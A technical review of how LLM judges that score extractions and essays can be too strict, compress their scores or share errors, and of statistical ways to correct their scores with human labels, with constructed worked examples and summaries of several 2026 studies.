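An agreement figure shows how often a judge and people differ, but not in which direction or on which candidates, so an audit looks for these patterns in the scores themselves. Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *QUARCH*, a benchmark of computer architecture questions, that an LLM judge agreed with human experts on 85.48% of free-form answers, compared with 90.75% agreement between people. The judge's disagreements could make the models' average accuracy 14.5 points too high if it accepted every disputed answer, 14.5 points too low if it rejected them all, or leave it correct if the errors cancelled out.

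With four levels, more can go wrong unseen. In a constructed example, people score 120 candidates and give each level to 30 of them. Three judges each match people on 90 candidates and are one level off on the other 30:

- The severe judge scores ten of the 1s, ten of the 2s and ten of the 3s one level too low.
- The compressed judge gives a 1 to half of the 0s and a 2 to half of the 3s.
- The third judge never uses level 1, and gives half of those candidates a 0 and half a 2.

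| Scores from | Number at 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Average | At level 2 or above | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 1.50 | 60 | – |
| Severe judge | 40, 30, 30, 20 | 1.25 | 50 | 0.90 |
| Compressed judge | 15, 45, 45, 15 | 1.50 | 60 | 0.88 |
| Judge that avoids level 1 | 45, 0, 45, 30 | 1.50 | 75 | 0.91 |

All three judges have an exact agreement of 75%, a within-one agreement of 100% and a plain kappa of 0.67. The judge that passes 15 extra candidates at a cut at level 2 has the highest weighted kappa.

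A ceiling, where nearly every candidate gets a 3, is a different kind of problem, because even a perfect judge can have it.

### Large differences in severity behind similar correlations

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. Each essay is scored on five competencies, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total of 0 to 1000. The judges used a written rubric without a reference answer and scored every essay three times. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

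All 12 judges had a correlation with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. The table shows five of the judges. The typical error is the root mean square error, and the last column removes the average difference from it, using √(error² − difference²).

| Judge | Average difference from people | Correlation | Weighted kappa | Typical error | Error without the average difference |
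|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 183 | 180 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 165 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 243 | 153 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, but their averages are 149 points apart. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation of the 12 judges and is the third strictest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest typical error of the 12, but the smallest once its severity is removed. Its error is large mainly because it is strict, and a correction based on human labels can largely remove that part of the error.

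The ENEM scores come from websites that mark practice essays, and the dataset doesn't record who gave them. It's therefore uncertain how strict each judge is compared with a trained examiner, but the 219-point span between the judges doesn't depend on the human scores. To compare the judges with trained raters, Sunkavalli used 1,400 English essays that two people had each scored. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1.0% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will tend to spread out more than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times the raters'.

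Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With the mark set at 600, 56% of all the ENEM essays passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's, and only 1% did the reverse. Repeated scoring wouldn't have exposed this severity, because each judge's scores were consistent from one run to the next.

A new version of a judge can also be more or less severe than the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A team that updated its judge between two tests of an extraction pipeline could mistake such a shift for a change in the pipeline. Scoring the same items with both versions can reveal the shift without human labels. With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes in the study. The smallest change, 19 points, took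 about 100 essays to detect.

Rewording the rubric can also change the judges' order of severity. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the order stayed nearly the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. For the English rubric tau was only 0.56, so a judge's severity under one prompt may be a poor guide to its severity under another.

In one preregistered test, Sunkavalli removed each judge's severity and found no effect beyond chance on the ranking of the judges by weighted kappa. The largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could have missed smaller reversals, and it applies to choosing a judge, not to ranking systems that different judges have scored.

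### Compression, and noise that looks like it

On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points higher than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. These differences reflect both compression and severity. The 12 judges were 88 points too strict on average, and correcting for this changes the differences to +150 and −128. Compression affected both ends about equally, and severity explains why the strongest essays lost so much more than the weakest gained.

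Even the adjusted figures are too large, because Sunkavalli grouped the essays by a human score that contains errors of its own. The top fifth includes some essays that got a lucky score, and a judge with no compression at all would score those lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose 70% of the variance in the human scores reflects real quality, which is in line with the correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 between the trained raters of the English essays. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the top and bottom fifths of a normal distribution lie on average 1.4 standard deviations from the mean. An uncompressed judge would then seem to be off by

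(1 − 0.7) × 1.4 × 180 ≈ 76 points

in each direction. That is about 150 of the 278 points between the two groups, or roughly half. Sunkavalli calls the original figures upper bounds for this reason.

When each item has two independent human scores, a better test is to group the items by one score and use the other as the standard. Sunkavalli ran this test on the four sets of English essays with 11 judges, because the provider had cut off access to the twelfth. All 11 compressed their scores on two of the sets. They didn't on the third, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, they became relatively more lenient as the essays got better. Because the results varied by set, a team can't assume either way whether its own judge compresses scores.

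Clinicians ask patients to draw a clock as a quick screening test for cognitive impairment, and score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, collected 597 drawings, about 100 at each level, and compared several LLMs with image models trained on scored drawings. GPT-5 was within one level of the human score for 92% of the drawings, about the same as the best trained model (91%). But its scores often differed from the human scores at the two ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, it gave a 0 to 34 and a 1 to 57. Of the 100 that people had scored 5, it gave a 5 to 22 and a 4 to 60.

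The errors at the two ends look alike but have different causes. At the bottom, GPT-5 gave too few 0s, but it usually gave them to the right drawings, and only two went to drawings that people had scored 1. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4 and to 22 that people had scored 5. GPT-5 apparently couldn't distinguish 4s from 5s, so rescaling its scores can't separate them. Zhang and colleagues instead take the 26 as a sign that GPT-5 is able to give the top score and merely avoids it, but a judge that merely avoided the top score would still give it mostly to the best drawings.

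A judge can only score a true 0 too high and a true 5 too low, so any error on these items is towards the middle. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the best trained model's. GPT-5 did make more of them, but the difference is smaller than the counts at the extremes suggest.

The researchers tried two remedies in the prompt:

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error in levels | Exact for true 0s | Exact for true 5s | Within one level |
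|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% | 92% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% | 94% |
| Without clinical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% | 87% |

Adding five examples per level more than doubled exact agreement at the top of the scale but made little difference at the bottom. Within-one agreement rose by only two points, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the improvement. Removing the clinical terms, to test whether medical language makes the model cautious, made the results worse. However, the reworded prompt also specified that the clock should show 11:10, which the original didn't, so removing the clinical terms may not be what made the judge stricter.

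Zhang and colleagues conclude that compression is an intrinsic tendency of current models. Their evidence is thin, because it comes from two changes to a prompt, one of which helped. The anchors may also be at fault, since they describe a 4 as "reasonably accurate" and a 5 as an "accurate depiction" without a rule for telling them apart. Zhang and colleagues didn't test more precise anchors.

### Judges that avoid the same levels

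Comparing several judges with one another may not reveal a level that they all avoid. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five scored samples from existing datasets with human ratings. Seven of these datasets mainly use ordered levels.

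One of these datasets, ELLIPSE, contains essays by English learners. People put 36.3% of its scores at the top two levels, 4 and 5, but neither Jev nor any of the LLM judges put more than 4.2% there, and they agreed exactly with people only 13% to 30% of the time. The Decider agreed exactly with them 47% or 51% of the time, depending on how the researchers posed the question. Individual human raters matched the average of the others 51% of the time.

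Reluctance to give top scores is one possible reason. Another is that the judges read the researchers' versions of the rubrics, while the human raters had followed each dataset's original instructions and perhaps some unwritten conventions.

The way researchers combine several ratings into one label also affects how severe a judge looks. In ELLIPSE, 46.8% of the average ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. The Decider scored an average of 0.46 levels below these labels and 0.23 below the unrounded averages. With halves rounded down, the difference disappeared. Similarly, on a match scale, if two experts give a candidate a 2 and a 3 and the team records a 3, a judge that gives it a 2 will look strict.

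On all seven datasets, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The average weighted kappa on ELLIPSE was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers, the corresponding values were 0.66 and 0.31. Rao and Callison-Burch then picked the 12 errors on each dataset about which Jev was most confident. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these 84 items, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed on many of these items, so not every repeated answer is a clear mistake. Still, agreement among judges is weak evidence that their scores are right. Taking the median of several judges' scores was not significantly more accurate than using the best judge alone.

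The study's chemistry data are the closest to extraction, because the judge checks whether a student's short answer contains a specified point. The five models matched a teaching assistant's verdict in 76% to 81% of cases. These were yes-or-no checks, so they did not test partial credit.

Choi and colleagues looked for such problems by fitting the threshold model to the scores of seven judges and calculating each judge's reliability. Reliability here is the share of variance in estimated quality that reflects differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates. Psychometricians usually want at least 0.7. When the judges scored the correctness of chatbot answers on five levels, their reliability ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, and only three of the seven reached 0.7.

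High reliability didn't guarantee agreement with people. When the judges scored generated and edited images from 0 to 10, they distinguished the images consistently, with reliability between 0.80 and 0.96, but correlations with human ratings were between −0.25 and 0.22. Their scores apparently reflected something other than what people were rating.

Choi and colleagues also varied the number of levels. For the naturalness of dialogue, reliability was 0.57 to 0.87 with three levels, 0.91 to 0.95 with five, and 0.81 to 0.95 with seven. The fourth and fifth levels seem to have recorded distinctions that the judges could repeat. However, the printed three-level prompt gives the scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 3 in another, and part of the gain may come from removing that contradiction. The test didn't show whether five levels brought the scores closer to people's.

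The fitted models also show possible signs of compression. In 136 of 140 combinations of judge and criterion, the gap in estimated quality between the highest-scored and lowest-scored items was wider under the judge's scores than under people's. Judges that reserve extreme scores for unusual items would produce this pattern. So would human ratings that are noisier than the judges', because more mediocre items would then get extreme scores by accident.

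### A ceiling with expert raters

When most scores are near the top of the scale, they can be hard to interpret, even if the raters were careful. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to extract the legal issues from Italian tax-court decisions, together with the facts, the reasoning and a summary of each. Two experts in tax law, rather than an LLM judge, rated the results from 1 to 5. The table covers the 28 issues that both experts rated. The figures in the first two rows and all the means, exact agreements and AC2 values come from the paper.

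| What the experts rated | Mean ratings | Exact agreement | Gwet's AC2 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the issue | 4.75 and 4.32 | 64.3% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Legal language | 4.89 and 4.79 | 89.3% | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Form of the summary | 4.86 and 4.93 | 78.6% | 0.98 | −0.11 (calculated) |
| Outcome of the issue | 5.00 and 5.00 | 100% | 1.00 | Undefined |

The published figures are enough to reconstruct the ratings for the form of the summary. One expert gave four 4s, the other gave two, and all their other ratings were 5s. They disagreed on six summaries, so they never marked down the same one. Chance agreement is (24 × 26 + 4 × 2) ÷ 28² = 0.806, slightly more than the observed 0.786, which makes kappa −0.11.

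Piccioli and colleagues use AC2 to avoid the kappa paradox, but an AC2 of 0.98 is no evidence that the experts could recognise a flawed summary. The experts disagreed most often about the generality of the issue, yet their ratings of it provide more evidence that they were responding to the same differences.

The high ratings also cover only what the pipeline extracted. It found 69.9% of the issues one expert had listed and 82.3% of the other's. A team that looked only at the ratings might overlook the missed issues and decide there was little left to improve.

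A lopsided mix of scores can make a judge look better than it is in the same way. On HelpSteer2, Rao and Callison-Burch tested a rule that gave every answer the same scores. It matched the human labels 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three LLM judges.

### Where a 0-to-3 match score is most exposed

None of these studies audited extractions scored from 0 to 3 against a reference. Applying their findings to the match scale is therefore an inference, and the examples below are invented.

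A strong extraction model will rarely return anything unrelated, so most of its scores will be 2s and 3s. Comparisons between strong models therefore depend almost entirely on the boundary between 2 and 3. Suppose 90% of system A's extractions deserve a 3 and the rest a 2, while system B has 70% and 30%. Their true averages are 2.9 and 2.7. If the judge gives a 2 to a fifth of the true 3s and a 3 to a fifth of the true 2s, the averages become 2.74 and 2.62, and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. Detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 60 candidates per system with perfect scores, but about 230 with this judge's scores. A judge that separated 3s from 2s as poorly as GPT-5 separated the top two levels of the clock scale would show no advantage for A, no matter how many candidates it scored.

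Ties add to the problem when a team compares the systems document by document. Even with perfectly accurate scoring, A and B would tie on about two thirds of the documents if the systems' errors were independent. A would win on 27% and B on 7%.

The middle levels separate weak systems more than strong ones. If a 2 earns half credit instead of none, a system with 30% of its scores at that level gains 15 points out of 100, while one with 4% gains 2. A scale that clearly distinguished last year's models may therefore barely distinguish this year's stronger ones.

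Errors that change little of the wording but have serious consequences are harder to find, because they may barely change the distribution of scores. Suppose 2% of a model's extractions contain a tenfold dose error, and the judge gives them a 3 when a toxicologist would give them a 0. The average score rises by 0.06. Nobody would notice, because with 100 candidates and a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the average is 0.09. The judge's severity, its use of the levels and its agreement with people could all look normal. A second LLM judge might also miss the errors, if judges repeat one another's errors on extractions as they did in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests.

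## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

A judge that is too strict or bunches its scores can still be useful to a team that knows how its scores relate to people's. People first have to score some of the same candidates. Researchers call what they then do with these labels "calibration", but the word covers three procedures:

- Prompt revision changes the judge's instructions until its scores match people's more closely.
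- Correcting totals leaves the judge as it is and adjusts its pass rate, average or distribution of scores afterwards.
- Score mapping replaces each individual score with a prediction of the score a person would give.

Corrected totals may be enough for a team comparing two extraction systems, but they don't make the individual scores more accurate, which a team needs if it accepts or rejects each extraction.

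### Revising the prompt

In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) tested whether language models could answer students' questions in a Python course. An expert wrote reference answers to 170 questions, and a judge scored other answers against them from 0 to 5.

To develop the judge, the researchers had an expert score 100 model-written answers with the same rubric. Half came from a run with no length limit, which produced wordy answers, and half from a run that asked for short answers, which sometimes left out key points. They plotted the judge's scores against the expert's, read the judge's explanations, and reworded the prompt and rubric, repeating this until further changes brought no significant improvement. The final prompt includes the line "Don't be afraid to give the maximum score of 5", which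 looks like a fix for a judge that underused the top score.

The revised judge matched the expert exactly on 55% of the answers and was within one level on 92%. Its linear-weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements in proportion to the number of levels between the scores, was 0.655. These figures are probably too favourable because the same 100 answers were used to revise the judge. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on 100 answers each, and every prompt has a long-run agreement rate of 50% with an expert. If the results were independent, the best prompt would match about 59% of the time by luck alone. The real effect is smaller because similar prompts make similar mistakes, but measuring it requires labels that weren't used in the revisions. With 40 such labels and 55% agreement, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 percentage points.

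Matching the expert more closely also doesn't help when the expert is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a student's program converts angles to radians but discards the results. A model's answer explains this and adds that the program should round the final distance instead of truncating it. The judge and the expert both took off a point for the extra remark, but it was correct, since the exercise requires rounding and the student's code truncates. The judge and the expert compared only the two answers, without seeing the exercise.

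### Correcting a pass rate

The simplest aggregate score to correct is a pass rate, such as the share of candidates scored 2 or above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It requires the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct candidates it passes) and specificity (the share of incorrect candidates it fails). Human labels determine which candidates are correct.

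If θ is the true share of correct candidates, the judge's pass rate p is the sum of its correct and false passes:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge passes 60% of candidates and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 57.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, 571 would then be correct. The judge would pass 514 of those and 86 of the 429 incorrect ones, for a total of 600, which matches the observed 60%.

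The same judge can be too lenient with one system and too strict with another. With these error rates, it overstates any true rate below 66.7% and understates any above it. An extraction system that is right 95% of the time would appear to be right only 86.5% of the time.

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are themselves estimates. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its standard error is

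√(p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec) ÷ m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens) ÷ m₁) ÷ (sens + spec − 1)

where n is the number of candidates the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled candidates that are incorrect and correct. With 1,000 judge scores and 100 labels of each kind, the 57.1% has a margin of about 8 points either way. People scoring 200 random candidates, with no judge at all, would estimate the same rate to within about 7 points.

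Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be to improve on the human labels alone. For a system with a true pass rate of 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach about 85% on both, even with unlimited judge scores. For a system with a true pass rate of 90%, it must reach about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. On Chatbot Arena, the correction's 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

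Statistics computed without human labels can't reveal a judge's error rates. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten facts. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so it didn't reveal the judge's mistakes. Comparison with the true labels showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the absent facts and rejected 0.1% of those present, and that five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. In such a case, rewriting those five items may help more than correcting the total score.

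### The four-level correction

Reducing a 0-to-3 scale to pass or fail makes the judge's sensitivity depend on the mix of scores. Suppose a judge passes 98% of the candidates that people score 3, but only 70% of those they score 2. Its sensitivity is 84% if the two levels are equally common and 95% if nine out of ten correct candidates are 3s. Error rates measured on a weak extraction system would therefore give the wrong correction for a strong one, even if the judge's pass rate at each level stays the same.

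A confusion matrix avoids this by recording how often the judge gives each score to candidates at each true level. Each column in this constructed example adds up to 100%:

| | True 0 | True 1 | True 2 | True 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gives 0 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge gives 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Judge gives 2 | 0% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Judge gives 3 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Each row gives one equation. For instance, the judge's share of 3s is 0.2 times the true share of 2s plus 0.8 times the true share of 3s. The correction solves the four equations together, which in matrix form is

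true shares = (confusion matrix)⁻¹ × judge's shares

Rare levels make the correction unstable. Suppose the true shares of 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s are 5%, 5%, 20% and 70%, and a team labels 100 candidates with exactly that mix. The column for true 1s is then estimated from only five candidates. The judge gives a true 1 a score of 0 10% of the time on average, but there is about an 8% chance that it does so for two or more of the five. Suppose it gives two of them a 0, two a 1 and one a 2, while the estimates in the other columns are exactly right. The last column of the next table shows the correction from this sample.

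| Level | True share | Judge's share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 4.5% | −0.4% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 29.0% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Average score | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.59 |

The share at level 0 is now negative, which is impossible, and the share at level 1 is more than twice the true value. The average is still closer to the truth than before, because the errors at the two lowest levels largely cancel.

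Lee and colleagues simulated a six-level scale with 1,000 items, 200 labels and a judge that chose the middle levels too often. On average, the judge gave the fourth level to about 312 items instead of the true 250, and the correction reduced this to about 265. But their standard errors imply that the corrected count at either middle level typically varied by about 37 items between runs. At the third level, where the raw count was only 22 items too high, a single corrected count could easily be further from the truth than the raw count.

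One suggested remedy for rare levels is to merge them or to assume that the judge confuses only neighbouring levels. Another is to label more candidates from the rare levels. If a team finds these candidates by sampling equal numbers at each of the judge's scores, it must reweight the sample before calculating the matrix, because the judge's rare scores will be overrepresented.

### SciLitBench's labelled subset

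In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) applied the pass-or-fail correction to a test of 22 open-weight models, which extracted information from 888 papers about automating literature reviews. For two open-ended fields, evaluation results and limitations, a judge decided which extracted statements matched the researchers' annotations and whether the source paper supported them. Zabaleta and Lin estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity from labels for 29,724 of its decisions on a subset of 100 papers.

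After correction, the best model on evaluation results recovered 30% of the annotated results, and the best model on limitations recovered 25% of the annotated limitations. These figures include only estimates that passed a quality check, which required labels of both kinds, a sensitivity and specificity that summed to more than 1.10, and a confidence interval narrower than 50 points. Of the 88 combinations of model, field and measure, 69 passed.

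That check is sensible but lenient. At its limit, the correction divides by only 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the specificity would move a recall of 30% by seven points. The highest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too high, which if anything strengthens the conclusion that the models missed most of the evidence. These figures are less reliable for ranking models with similar recall.

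### Prediction-powered inference

An average score can be corrected without a confusion matrix. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. For a judge, the method has three steps:

1. Average the judge's scores over all the unlabelled candidates.
2. On the labelled candidates, calculate the judge's average score minus the people's. This difference is the "rectifier".
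3. Subtract the rectifier from the first average.

Suppose the judge averages 2.45 on 10,000 unlabelled candidates. On 200 labelled ones it averages 2.40 and people average 2.52. The rectifier is −0.12, so the corrected average is 2.57. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human) ÷ labelled candidates + variance of judge ÷ unlabelled candidates)

If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the differences and 0.9 for both sets of scores, the margin is 0.07, compared with 0.12 from the 200 human scores alone. People would have to score about 600 candidates to reach 0.07 without the judge. The method can also correct the share of candidates at each level, and therefore the whole distribution, without inverting a matrix.

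A poor judge doesn't bias the result, but it can make the margin wider than with human scores alone. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge contributes:

corrected average = human average on the labelled set + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled set − judge's average on the labelled set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. This version sets λ from the data, so a judge whose scores are mostly noise gets little weight.

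The basic version assumes that the labelled and unlabelled candidates come from the same population and that the predictions don't depend on the labelled data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses the second condition, which a team breaks if it uses the same labels to revise the judge's prompt. The judge will then match people better on the labelled candidates than on the unlabelled ones, so the rectifier will be too small.

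Breaking the first condition can make the corrected estimate less accurate than the uncorrected one. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 55% of a labelled set in which half the candidates are correct, so the rectifier is 5 points. If 90% of the new candidates are correct, the judge passes 83%, and subtracting 5 points gives 78%. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity gives exactly 90%, so it is better for labels from an older dataset, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need that assumption when a team can label a random sample of the candidates it wants to evaluate.

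### Reusing labels for another system

A judge's error rates often change from one system to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
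|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| One set of error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate error rates for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| *PPI++*, separate labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates turned a small lead for Gemma into a large and apparently certain lead for Qwen. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than chance. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. *PPI++* correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated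 its lead.

In the mathematics results, the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the two models, yet correcting both models' scores with the same error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. Relying on a quick check for such a difference is therefore risky. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when they are low or differ between models. The verdicts in this test were yes-or-no. A four-level scale has more error rates that can differ between systems, so using the same rates for every system is probably no safer.

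### Adjusting individual scores

Before it writes a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Probability-weighted scoring uses these probabilities instead of only the chosen level:

score = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3)

| Candidate | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Most likely level | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 3 | 2.85 |
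| B | 2% | 8% | 35% | 55% | 3 | 2.43 |
| C | 19% | 0% | 0% | 81% | 3 | 2.43 |

All three candidates would normally get a 3, but the weighted score ranks A above the others. This breaks ties without human labels. However, B and C have the same weighted score for different reasons. B's score is lower mainly because a detail may be missing, while C could be a sentence with a wrong dose that the judge nearly rejected. A team looking for serious errors should check P(0) as well as the weighted score.

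The judge's probabilities also needn't match how people score. When a judge puts 90% on level 3, people may give a 3 only 70% of the time. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) use human ratings to learn how the two are related. They ask the model several questions about each text and feed its probabilities for all the answers into a small neural network, which predicts how each human rater would score the text. Some of the network's parameters are shared between raters, and others are specific to one rater.

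In conversations where people sought information from an AI system, a calibrated model used nine questions to predict users' overall satisfaction on a 1-to-4 scale. Its root mean square error was below 0.5, about half that of the uncalibrated model. That scale has four levels, like the 0-to-3 match scale, but rating satisfaction with a conversation is different from judging whether a dose is right. Minimising squared error also pulls predictions for doubtful cases towards the middle of the scale, so counting the predicted 3s could understate how many 3s people would give.

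### Weighting several judges without labels

*AGORA* fits the graded response model to several judges' scores without using human labels. It estimates each judge's discrimination, which is how sharply the judge separates good items from bad ones, from a common pattern in those scores. A judge with twice the discrimination of another gets roughly four times the weight, adjusted for how close the item is to that judge's thresholds.

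The model has four parameters per judge on a four-level scale, one for discrimination and three for thresholds. The older Dawid–Skene method estimates a full confusion matrix for each judge, which takes 12 parameters. The next table shows the average rank correlation with human ratings when random groups of five judges scored 50 items.

| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
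| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.715 | 0.441 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.702 | 0.420 |
| *AGORA* | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.450 |

*AGORA*'s gains over a plain average are small but consistent. It did better in at least 95% of the 100 groups on every dataset. But these gains are in rank correlation, which ignores how strict the judges are, and *AGORA* converts its estimates back to the judges' average scale. If all five judges are too strict, the combined score will be too low. The method also keeps any mistakes the judges share, so a team still needs human labels to find them.

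### Information that the reported score leaves out

A judge's internal activity can contain more information about quality than its score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B score 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before it gave a score, then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict expert ratings from a few dozen features of those activations. The table shows agreement with the experts' median rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on 320 summaries not used in training.

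| Criterion | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe did better in seven of the eight cases, although its lead on relevance was small enough to be due to chance. It also had an advantage, because it learned from 1,280 expert-rated summaries and the judge learned from none. Fitting the judge's output to expert ratings in the same way narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The prompt may also have contributed to the poor fluency scores, because it asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

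A team with an open-weight judge and many labels could use a probe to check whether low agreement comes from what the judge fails to detect or from how it turns what it detects into a score. Haldar and colleagues propose the probe for this diagnosis, not as a replacement for the judge's score. They didn't test it on extractions, and summaries of the same articles could appear in both the training and test data.

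### What a correction can't restore

A correction applies only to the judge version, rubric and kind of candidate used to estimate it. A new version can be much stricter than the last, as the essay-scoring audit found, and rewording an anchor can move the boundary between two scores. A change in the kind of candidate is easier to overlook. Van Mullem and colleagues developed their judge on answers written by models, then used it to compare models with teachers. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.34 and the teachers 2.93. If the judge is 0.4 points stricter with teachers' answers than an expert would be, that explains nearly all of the gap. The 100 labelled answers can't rule this out.

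If the judge gives true 2s and true 3s each score with the same probabilities, two columns of the confusion matrix are identical and the matrix has no inverse. Many mixes of 2s and 3s would then produce the same scores, so the correction cannot recover the true mix.

Correcting the average score doesn't correct the scores of individual candidates. If 2% of a judge's 3s should be 0s because of a tenfold dose error, a mapping based only on the reported score can correct the average by replacing every 3 with 2.94. But it gives 2.94 to both "10 mg/kg" and "100 mg/kg", so someone still has to check the dose against the source.
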